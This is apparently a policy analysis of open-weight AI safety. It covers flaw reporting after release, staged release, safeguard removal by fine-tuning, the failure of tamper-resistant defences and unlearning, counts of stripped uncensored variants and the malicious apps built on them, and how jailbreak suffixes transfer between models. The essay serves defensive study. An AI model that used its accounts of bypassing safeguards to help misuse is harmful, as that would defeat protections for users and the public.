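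Some tests are illegal even if the model's licence permits them. In many countries, a researcher who checks whether an image model can produce sexual images of children commits a crime if it does. The British government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised organisations carry out such tests, but an exemption of that kind doesn't cover volunteers working independently.

### Shared tools

Outsiders also build tools that other people use, which a count of tests and testers leaves out. The best-developed case for the value of this work comes from a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of that meeting, concludes that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, through safeguards that many groups build and adapt, and through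 oversight from different cultures. Mozilla and Columbia University paid for the meeting, and the paper's authors include academics and employees of Meta, Mistral, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face.

Gemma Scope, for example, is an open set of tools for breaking the activations inside Google's Gemma models into patterns that people can interpret. Researchers who couldn't afford to build such tools can download them. Open tools also give control to the companies that use them, because no supplier can change a safety filter without warning.

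A shared tool can help outsiders and also lead developers to do more safety work themselves. If FAR.AI's toolkit makes it cheaper to test a modified model, Meta and Mistral can run more such tests for the same money.

But Gemma Scope is an example of a developer helping outsiders, because Google DeepMind made it. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists the company's own research software for AI agents among the contributions to the Open Secure AI Alliance. Many of the best-known open tools come from firms with a commercial interest in wider use of open models, though volunteers could also build the tools that François and colleagues want.

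According to the proceedings, developers who build on open models face duplicate tools that often don't work together. The proceedings also describe weak defences for AI agents and too few safety tests for models that handle images or sound and for languages other than English. TukaBench has since filled part of the language gap.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also supports more outside work, and calls for public funders, charities and investors to pay for it. It still gives developers primary responsibility for building safeguards into their models. François and colleagues observe that, where regulation is absent or unsettled, developers often adopt safety measures because they fear for their reputation. They also report that existing tools quickly fall behind as new models and uses appear. Somebody has to keep updating them, as Daniel Stenberg does for curl, and a grant to build a tool seldom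 pays for that.

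## What is a flaw report worth once the weights cannot be recalled?

Outsiders do find serious flaws in open-weight models, though often months after release, when the developer can no longer correct every copy.

### From report to repair

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, and users quickly noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday night to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day and replaced the faulty version for every user, including those who had never heard of the complaints.

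Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so the company went ahead. It had no specific test for flattery. The complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update and plan more safety work of its own. It promised to add a test for flattery and to let problems of this kind block a release.

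Suppose a university team had found the same flattery in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that Casper and colleagues contrast with GPT-4o. OpenAI's engineers would first have to reproduce it, which can be difficult because the team may have run a compressed copy of the model. Compression, hardware and software versions can change a model's answers, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). The engineers would then train the model further, check that they had not damaged anything else, and publish new weights.

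Up to this point, the work is like repairing a closed model that has no sound earlier version to go back to. But volunteers and companies convert popular open-weight models into smaller or faster formats, and after the developer publishes the corrected weights, they have to use those weights to remake each converted copy.

A model can have many of these copies. The model card for *GLM-5.3*, which Z.AI released in August 2026, lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones on Hugging Face. About a week after the release, one set of compressed copies had 74,544 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the original, according to *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian IT firm noze. Someone using a compressed copy may never look at Z.AI's page, where a correction would appear.

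Tse and colleagues point out that a large share of the applications built on open weights depend on a few base models, so one unfixed flaw can make many of them fail in the same way. Each company behind those applications would have to install the fix and check that its product still worked.

### Who wants the correction?

A hospital wants a corrected model if its chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug, but someone who has discovered that a model will help them write malware wants to keep the old version.

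Suppose a million copies of an open-weight model are in use, and malware writers have 1,000 of them. Outsiders report that the model sometimes gives wrong drug doses and that it helps people write malware. The developer publishes a version that corrects both faults. Users update 40% of the copies, but the malware writers all keep the old version.

| | Before the correction | After it, with open weights | After it, if the model were closed |
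|---|---|---|---|
| Copies or accounts that can give a wrong dose | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Malware writers the model helps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, until they find another way round the safeguards |

If every honest user updated, the first figure would fall to 1,000 but the second would not change, so a developer could report a 99.9% update rate without having done anything about the malware.

For accidental faults, the share of copies that are updated also matters less than who runs them. One hosting company's copy may serve more people than 100,000 private copies. If the updated 40% included the hosts that handle 90% of all requests, wrong doses would fall by about 90%. An outsider who finds such a fault can therefore do a lot of good by telling a few large hosts.

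A correction can also hinder people who look for the model later, because they have to find the old weights elsewhere if the developer and the hosting platforms take them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for many casual misusers but not for motivated ones.

Flaws in software and flaws in open-weight models also need to be published differently. People who find a software flaw usually keep the details secret until a fix is out, because they expect most users to install it. A method for getting malware out of an open-weight model stays useful to attackers indefinitely, so waiting doesn't make it safe to publish. But if the tester tells no one, companies that run the model won't know to block the method. The tester can tell the large hosts exactly how it works and tell the public only what kind of harm it allows.

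### How long do old versions stay in use?

No developer seems to publish how many users of an open-weight model move to a corrected version, so the 40% in the example is a guess. Download counts are a poor guide because they don't show which copies people have stopped using, though they do show that demand for old models can last for years. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, still had millions of downloads a month on Hugging Face in 2025. Many of these downloads were probably for automated tests and students' experiments, where the model's age does no harm.

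Users may also prefer a version with a known fault. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Some of them missed the older model's warmth, which is close to the flattery that OpenAI had tried to reduce. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, these users could have kept it. Accidental faults are therefore not always easy to separate from misuse, because some users may like the fault that harms them.

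Permanent access to the old weights does help testers, who can run the old and new versions side by side to check whether a correction worked. A closed provider can withdraw the flawed version, which also removes the evidence of the flaw.

### The child abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-documented case of a late discovery concerns training data. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, an automatically collected list of links to about 5.85 billion captioned images on the web. Developers trained several versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, on parts of it.

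In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the list for images of child sexual abuse. He narrowed the search using LAION's own scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. To avoid looking at the images himself, he had software compare their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and he asked the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to verify matches. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), gives 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, since many links no longer worked and the fingerprint lists were incomplete.

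LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. People who had downloaded the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the links LAION had removed, but LAION could not make them do so.

Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, left it on Hugging Face until August 2024, about eight months after his report. By then many people had copies, and some of them soon uploaded one to the same site.

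Stability AI had already released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, trained on more carefully filtered images with most sexual content removed. Many users disliked the results and stayed with 1.5, so the new version replaced the old one only for people who were satisfied with what the filtered model could produce.

Removing the illegal images earlier might not have been enough. Thiel thought the images probably had some influence on the models, but a model trained on legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. He recommended keeping pictures of children out of the training data of any model also trained on explicit material, which is more useful to the next developer than a list of bad links.

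The case supports openness in one respect. Thiel could search the training data only because LAION had published it, and no outsider could do the same for Llama or gpt-oss. But a developer could have arranged the fingerprint comparison before training, which could have kept the known images out of the models. Because an outsider did it more than a year after Stable Diffusion's release, it cleaned up the dataset but not the models already released.

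### What can a late report still change?

A late report can still improve the developer's next model, if the developer makes one and reads the report. CAISI finished assessing Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its release, and found that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. That was too late to change GLM-5.2, but Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, built on the same base model, five weeks later, so the assessment could have informed its plans for the new model. Even so, Z.AI writes in the model card that GLM-5.3's cyber capability developed faster than the company expected.

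Developers take longer to act on some findings. Casper and colleagues explain that a developer may not discover that its data filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Few developers would do that for a model they have already released. A report is much easier to act on if it arrives while they are still choosing the data for their next model.

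Outsiders can also turn a finding into a guard model without waiting for the developer. The gpt-oss-safeguard models show how this works, although OpenAI made them itself. They are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to judge whether a text breaks a written policy. If testers discover that a model gives dangerous dieting advice to teenagers, someone can write a rule against it, and a company can add the rule to its guard model's policy the same day. This protects the company's users without changing the main model's weights.

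Findings published after a model's release also help people who don't use it prepare for attacks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A bank can use this estimate to judge how soon attackers will have an open-weight model as capable as today's best closed ones, and repair its systems before then.

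Tests run after release can also reassure people, which is useful to a regulator considering a ban on models like Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, cites the joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3. In 41 tasks, the model never achieved the most severe outcome, which was running code of its own choosing on the target system. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks.

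For regulators, late findings may matter most in deciding how cautious to be before the next release. Tse and colleagues recommend that extra precautions start at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot add controls later. Evidence of what people did with released models would help show how much lower that level should be.

### Where should the report go?

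Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model has to reach the developer, the hosting companies, the people who made compressed copies and the companies that built products on it. There is no established way to do this. GLM-5.3's public discussion board on Hugging Face has threads titled "Behavioral problems" and "Security issue: ZCode" among posts about prices and benchmark scores. Anyone can read such a board, including users who need a warning and attackers who could exploit the flaw.

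*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, makes a more orderly proposal. Flaw reports would follow a standard form, so that developers can reproduce the flaws and rank them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers who follow the rules from legal action. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, since the same flaw may exist in several companies' models.

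The last proposal matters most for open weights. A closed provider can act on a report alone, so a good way to receive reports may be enough. The developer of an open-weight model needs help from people it may not know, including those who have published variants of the model. Casper and colleagues describe techniques for inferring from a variant's weights which model it descends from. A reporting centre could use these to find some of the variants that probably share a flaw and notify their publishers.

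But a reporting centre would also need someone to assess the reports, and that work can quickly overwhelm a small team, as curl's maintainers have found. Developers of large models can afford the staff, but the makers of compressed copies, many of them hobbyists, probably can't.

Licences could give developers some influence over the largest hosts. noze describes an unusual clause in GLM-5.3's licence that requires a company to pass a Z.AI security review before using the model commercially if it sells access to models and has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months. Z.AI decides what the review covers, so it could ask the host to name a contact for flaw reports and promise to install corrections. The clause doesn't cover smaller hosts, private copies or GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that people had downloaded nearly five times as often by 2 September.

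### Outside testing before release

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by letting outsiders test a model while it can still be changed. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a few selected testers or through a service it controls, and publishes the weights later or not at all.

Each stage allows different tests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American developer Thinking Machines, describes starting with security teams, who can send the model requests to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Testers who fine-tune the model on the developer's machines can see what a modified version could do, while the developer can still monitor them and cut off their access. Vetted researchers can get access to the weights themselves. Monitored public use then shows how ordinary people misuse the model.

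A stage is more informative the more it resembles open release, but also riskier. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using a fine-tuning service as a stage will typically not want to block harmful training examples, because it needs to see what people would do with the weights. Thinking Machines stresses that a provider can keep its guardrails in place at this stage. Doing so would make the stage safer, but the developer would learn less about what will happen when the guardrails are gone.

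Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote a risk framework together, so Concordia AI is not an independent observer, but the delay was a real change from releasing the weights on the first day.

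The published results from Z.AI's partners mostly concern other people's software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and six security companies or teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, that worked with Z.AI. Their trials of GLM-5.3 found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Software makers can repair these before attackers use the model to find them, which is a good reason to delay a release. The vulnerability count does not measure how well the model refuses an attacker's requests.

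Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights people download. The model card explains in detail how Z.AI measured the model's hacking ability but does not report what the partners found about its safeguards or whether Z.AI changed anything as a result.

Z.AI also had little time to make changes. noze dates the release of the weights to 25 August, 11 days after the announcement. That is long enough to add some refusal training but not to filter the training data and train a new base model. Z.AI had made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, and GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June. If the partners had found dangerous knowledge in the shared base model, Z.AI would have had to train a new one to keep that knowledge out of GLM-5.3, and everybody would still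 have had GLM-5.2.

Later tests suggest that the delay did not produce strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but anyone with enough computing power can download the model and check the result.

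Thinking Machines gives a fuller account of its release. Before publishing the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small, it evaluated them internally and trained versions that would comply with harmful requests. It also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable people such as those at risk of suicide, FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

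The outside testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. Thinking Machines released its models and does not report changing anything in response to the tests, though there may have been nothing that needed changing. The test results could have led the company to stop or delay the release, which is impossible once the weights are out. The company also ran similar tests itself instead of leaving them to the four outside organisations.

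Thinking Machines says it still has to work out what evidence justifies moving from one stage to the next, and it plans to publish criteria for access and for stopping. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have changed the decision.

Some technical methods could add further stages between a hosted service and open weights. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, so that users can't run the rest without it. But this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Encrypted models that need the developer's cooperation to run are further off. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Casper and colleagues report that current encryption methods handle only tens of millions.

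The standard Thinking Machines used also has a weakness because open weights cannot be recalled. The company compared Inkling with open-weight models that were already available, which include models whose flaws outsiders found too late. An open-weight model that proves too dangerous stays in the comparison permanently, whereas the provider of a closed model could withdraw it and so remove it from later comparisons. Each release that is only slightly more dangerous than the last can pass this test and then become part of the comparison for the next one. Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one, and recommend that developers periodically review the total.

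## How much of the shared work do modified copies without safeguards undo?

Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, a stripped variant, on the same website as the original, and some outsiders do. Removing a model's refusals can take an afternoon, even if developers and outsiders spent months improving them.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model learns most of what it knows in its main training run, on trillions of words of text. Safety training comes afterwards, is much shorter, and mostly teaches the model which requests to refuse. It leaves most of the model's knowledge of viruses or malware in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier paper that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a model's abilities. Further training can remove the refusals without teaching the model anything new.

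In FAR.AI's experiments with *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, most intact Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while versions stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95%. The models scored about the same on biology questions with and without safeguards, so the safety training had suppressed dangerous answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

People can also weaken refusals by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training on harmless, commonly used examples degrades a model's safety training, though less than hostile training does. Each new example adjusts weights that may also help produce refusals, and a set of medical notes contains no refusals to reinforce that behavior. A clinic that adapts a model for note-taking, or a volunteer who publishes an improved version, could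 make the model less safe without noticing.

### Defences that did not last

Researchers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning that they survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues presented a defence that they described as the first to withstand the rigorous tests they considered.

Later that year Qi's team published its own tests of that defence and one other. According to FAR.AI, small changes in how an attacker trained the model could remove even these safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues add that the defence from Tamirisa's team made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) extends the tests to six defences from a list of fifteen. Because a defence can look stronger than it is when a test stops early, the study tracks harmfulness as the attacker keeps training.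 It also explains why such defences erode.

According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance that independent testers have confirmed is only several hundred training steps. Papers that introduce defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of this difference comes from the units, because one step can use several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800. People who design a defence also tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind. Defences that last longer usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

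Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a model after training, has done no better. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

Outside scrutiny is most useful in cases like this. Without it, a developer might have released a dangerous model in the belief that nobody could remove its safeguards. But it has mostly shown what doesn't work, and nobody has yet found a replacement safeguard that can be added to a finished model.

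### Removing the knowledge before training

Filtering the training data avoids the problem because it leaves no hidden knowledge for further training to uncover. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the text. For the most heavily filtered model, a program removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training run. In a less strict version, a second program checked the documents flagged in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back.

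The team then tested the models with questions about harmless biology that is also relevant to weapons. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer got 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The filtered models knew much less of this biology but did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid an alternative defence that the team had added after training.

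These results are the best so far, but O'Brien's team attacked its own models, so the 10,000 steps are not directly comparable with the several hundred that independent testers have confirmed. O'Brien and Casper led both this study and the survey that gives the lower figure. The models were also small and not meant to compete with leading ones. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering.

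The longest attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which a small company could afford. Filtering would therefore stop such a company only if the right training text is hard to assemble, and Casper and colleagues don't know how much of an obstacle that is.

Filtered models can still use dangerous knowledge that a user supplies. In a test with 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, adding a second defence after training largely prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passages.

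It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. Casper and colleagues are less reassured, because experts search the scientific literature better than novices, and the same may be true of models. A model that hasn't been trained on virology might fail to identify the relevant paper. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

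Whether filtering works also depends on the subject. It appears to work for whole fields of science, but not for simple tendencies such as writing offensive text, or for very narrow topics. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter out, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to help a company repair its software. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate uses, so a developer has little commercial reason to remove it.

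### How many stripped variants exist?

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count. The security firm searched Hugging Face for models and datasets published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and had GPT-5 sort 17,727 results. GPT-5 identified 12,360 of them as connected with removing safeguards.

| What the repository contains | Number |
|---|---|
| An original stripped variant | 3,471 |
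| A compressed copy of a stripped variant | 8,164 |
| A stripped variant merged with another model | 547 |
| A dataset for malicious use | 178 |

Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, and the researchers don't know how many copies without safeguards they missed. But 10a Labs cites two other studies that counted 8,608 and about 11,000 such copies using different methods, so the scale is probably right.

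Models with their safeguards removed, and copies of those models, make up less than 1% of the models on Hugging Face. That share doesn't measure how much people use them, because 10a Labs counted repositories, not downloads. Downloads are concentrated in relatively few models, so the 12,360 repositories could account for a lot of use or almost none.

At least 1,055 people or groups have produced stripped variants, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies, which ordinary computers can run. One account belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of them stripped variants. He seems to be providing a general service, not trying to spread unsafe models.

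Some of the demand for models without safeguards is commercial. One AI service paid a well-known producer of such models to make a version of a Mistral model without safeguards, which the service offers to its customers. Other people then published 73 converted copies of that version.

Production of modified copies without safeguards rose from about 89 new originals a month to about 338 after a free tool automated the work in late 2025. Producers mostly choose the model families that safety testers also favour, above all Llama and Qwen, probably because these are the most widely used. Of the copies, 41% have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer.

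### What happens to the rules on use

Developers can also try to limit misuse through licences and policies that forbid certain uses. These rules seldom reach the people who use a modified copy, and most developers of popular models don't set any. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had documentation that mentioned an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences, which let people use a model for almost anything. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' documentation and licences don't mention it.

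People who build on a model often drop the restrictions its developer set. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from models to the applications built with them. When a model's licence restricted its use, the application kept that type of licence in only 0.4% of cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that 37.5% of the AI supply chains it examined lost at least one category of licence.

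These losses matter less than they seem to, because someone planning a fraud would ignore the licence anyway. The losses affect honest developers, who might have obeyed a rule against, say, giving medical advice if they had seen it.

### Fewer refusals or more harm?

Many people have good reasons to want a model that refuses less, as Hugging Face's investigators did after the attack in July 2026. Novelists may want one that will write about murder, and researchers who simulate how people behave online need one that can produce toxic comments. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give an example of such a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and say that most closed models would suppress the output.

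To find out how people use stripped variants, 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications that use or recommend one and have public code on GitHub. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. GPT-5 classified 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

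The 25% is a rough guide to intentions, not a measure of harm. Most of these applications appear to have small audiences. Together they had a little over 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), or about seven each, and some may never have had a user. But the count leaves out competent criminals, who matter most and have no reason to publish their code.

The best-documented harm comes from image models. Casper et al. and Bengio et al. both report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The people making these images needed a model they could retrain and run without anyone monitoring them, and it didn't have to match the best closed models.

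The evidence is weaker for text models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found variants trained specifically for malicious tasks, but the existence of these variants doesn't show how many people they have harmed, or whether attackers could have done the same harm without them.

### Is "offset" the right word?

The number of stripped variants hardly affects how much of outsiders' safety work they undo. Any number of people can copy the same file, so one good variant serves everyone who wants it, and the next thousand add little. This fits what 10a Labs found on GitHub, where a single family of variants powers 30% of the applications. The growth in new applications also started in mid-2025, months before the automated tool increased the supply of variants.

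No number of outside improvements to a model's refusals will prevent misuse of a variant whose safeguards have been removed. In Varian's comparison with a city's defences, the stripped variant is the lowest point of the wall, and raising the rest doesn't help. The improvements still protect people who use the official model, and they hinder would-be misusers who don't know about stripped variants or can't be bothered to find one.

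An invented example shows how much depends on that last group. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests, and 40% of them go to stripped variants, which comply with 95% of those they receive. The rest go to the official model, which refuses 80%. When either model complies, its answer is correct 80% of the time. The table gives the number of correct harmful answers, and how it changes if outsiders help raise the official model's refusal rate to 99%, or if the developer's filtering halves the share of answers that are correct.

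| | 40% of harmful requests go to stripped variants | 80% go to stripped variants |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 400 | 640 |
| Better refusals in the official model | 309 | 610 |
| Filtered training data | 200 | 320 |

Better refusals reduce harmful answers by 23% if most misusers stay with the official model, but by only 5% if most of them switch. Filtering reduces them by half in both cases, because stripping a model's safeguards doesn't restore the missing knowledge. Filtering would help less if users retrained the model or supplied the knowledge themselves. Nobody has measured what share of harmful requests goes to stripped variants, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

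Research findings also remain useful after someone removes a model's safeguards. A test that revealed a dangerous capability is still valid, and a better filter can protect every model that a developer trains with it. But anyone can use published findings. One technique that people now use to remove safeguards came from a 2024 paper on how refusals work inside models, which required access to model weights. FAR.AI uses the same technique to measure what a model can do without its safeguards. The paper therefore helped both testers and people who remove safeguards, and it is hard to see how it could have helped only one group.

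### Would the harm happen anyway?

Supporters of open weights reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk. If a model stripped of its safeguards explains only what a web search would find, it adds little to what people could already do.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most studies hadn't compared open models with closed ones or with existing technology. The evidence of added risk was weak for several kinds of misuse, but they did not conclude that the risk was low in general. They asked for better studies and expected the answer to change as models and society's defences developed.

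Marginal risk has changed most in cybersecurity. Kapoor and colleagues cited automated searches for software vulnerabilities as an example of low marginal risk, since tools for this existed long before language models. In August 2026, Z.AI's partners found more than 2,000 verified vulnerabilities with GLM-5.3. It is no longer plausible that a copy of such a model without safeguards offers attackers nothing new. Defenders can use the same ability, however, so this doesn't prove that the release did more harm than good.

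The results from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* support the same conclusion. FAR.AI estimated a model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying its score on questions about hazardous subjects by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. In most models with safeguards, the estimate for biology stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, because larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. Without safeguards, the estimate rose with size. The smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters, answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, about 85%. If both complied with 95% of dangerous requests, their estimates would be 0.52 and 0.81.

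That comparison understates the difference, because guessing alone would score 25%. After correcting for guessing, the small model scored about 40% and the large one about 80%. Most tests of models with intact safeguards don't show this growth, so a developer could release increasingly dangerous models that all look equally safe.

The pattern held in both families that FAR.AI tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, but these are only two families, and both are now old. The estimate also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones on the same subject. Still, most stripped variants are probably much less dangerous than you might expect from their number, because so many are small, and the few made from the largest models deserve most of the attention.

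Marginal risk also depends on how far open models trail closed ones, since anyone can already use the best closed models, though with safeguards and monitoring. Casper and colleagues put the lag at six to 12 months across general capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Its estimate for 2025 models was longer, but the lag may not have shrunk much, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one covers only one model, GLM-5.2.

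Open-weight models roughly match the best closed models after four to seven months, and attackers can then use those capabilities without any monitoring. Until then, skilled attackers can often bypass the closed models' safeguards, but they risk losing their accounts each time.

The lag is more dangerous the longer people need to prepare. A few months may be long enough for a bank to repair a known flaw but much too short for anyone to develop a vaccine.

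Comparing each release with the models already available also lets small increases in risk add up, as Tse and colleagues warn. If each of 20 releases raised the risk by 5% over the previous one, no single increase would look alarming, but the risk would end up at more than two and a half times its original level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first setting a fixed limit on acceptable risk, then measuring each addition against it. It also notes that better defences can keep the added risk low even as models improve.

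Marginal risk is therefore a sound way to judge a release, but it does not excuse every open model. Removing the safeguards from a small text model changes little if the model only provides information available in any library. The claim that the harm would happen anyway is much harder to defend for abuse imagery, because modified open models are already the most common tools for making it.

### What stripping does to incentives

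The earlier worked example can show how much stripping weakens a developer's reason to train refusals. A developer that bore all the harm from its model, with potential harm 20 times the cost of a unit of safety effort, supplied 3.0 units. Suppose now that a share *w* of the harm comes through stripped variants, which refusal training can't affect. The developer's best choice becomes

*s* = ln((1 − *w*)·*L*/*c*),

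where *L* is the potential harm and *c* the cost of a unit of effort, as before. If *w* is 40%, the developer supplies 2.5 units of refusal training, and if it is 80%, only 1.4.

Filtering keeps its full value in this example because stripping doesn't undo it. A developer that relied on filtering alone would supply 3.0 units, or 2.3 if each unit cost twice as much as refusal training. So when most of the harm comes through stripped variants, the developer does better to spend before release, even on more expensive work. The same reasoning favours testing deliberately modified versions, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, because these tests show what the model can do without its refusals.

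Meta or Mistral could sensibly reduce refusal training because people strip safeguards from their models, even if neither company is leaving safety work to the community.

Outsiders face a similar choice. A company that runs the official model for its own customers still benefits from improving the model's refusals, because those customers can't replace the model with a copy that lacks safeguards. A researcher who wants to prevent deliberate misuse will usually achieve more by working on filters or measuring capabilities, though filters help only if a developer uses them.

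Filtering needs little computing power, so the larger cost to the developer may be lost business from drug companies and universities, which have less use for a model that knows less biology. Most of the benefit goes to people who have never used the developer's model.

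## Do attacks found on open-weight models carry over to closed ones?

An input that makes one model misbehave sometimes works on another. Researchers call this transfer. Someone who finds an attack on a downloaded copy of Llama can try it on GPT-5 or Claude, and OpenAI or Anthropic can use a defence that someone else developed on Llama.

### Why one attack can work on several models

The usual explanation for why attacks carry over is that developers train their models on similar text, so the models represent requests in similar ways. A model tends to refuse a request when its activations resemble those that harmful requests usually produce. Wording that removes this resemblance in one model may also remove it in another. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied four small open-weight models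 and found that the attacks that carried over best were mainly those that moved a model's activations furthest from its pattern for refusal.

Zou, Wang and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that attacks developed on small open models succeeded on up to 86.6% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% to Claude 1 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2.

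In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) disputed the idea that such attacks work on every model. They reproduced the result for GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Transfer among 13 open models was inconsistent, even within one family. Attacks built on either of two Llama 2 models of different sizes failed on the other. The researchers also pointed out that closed providers may have blocked the published attacks without telling anyone, so an attack's failure on GPT-4 in 2024 is weak evidence about whether it worked in 2023.

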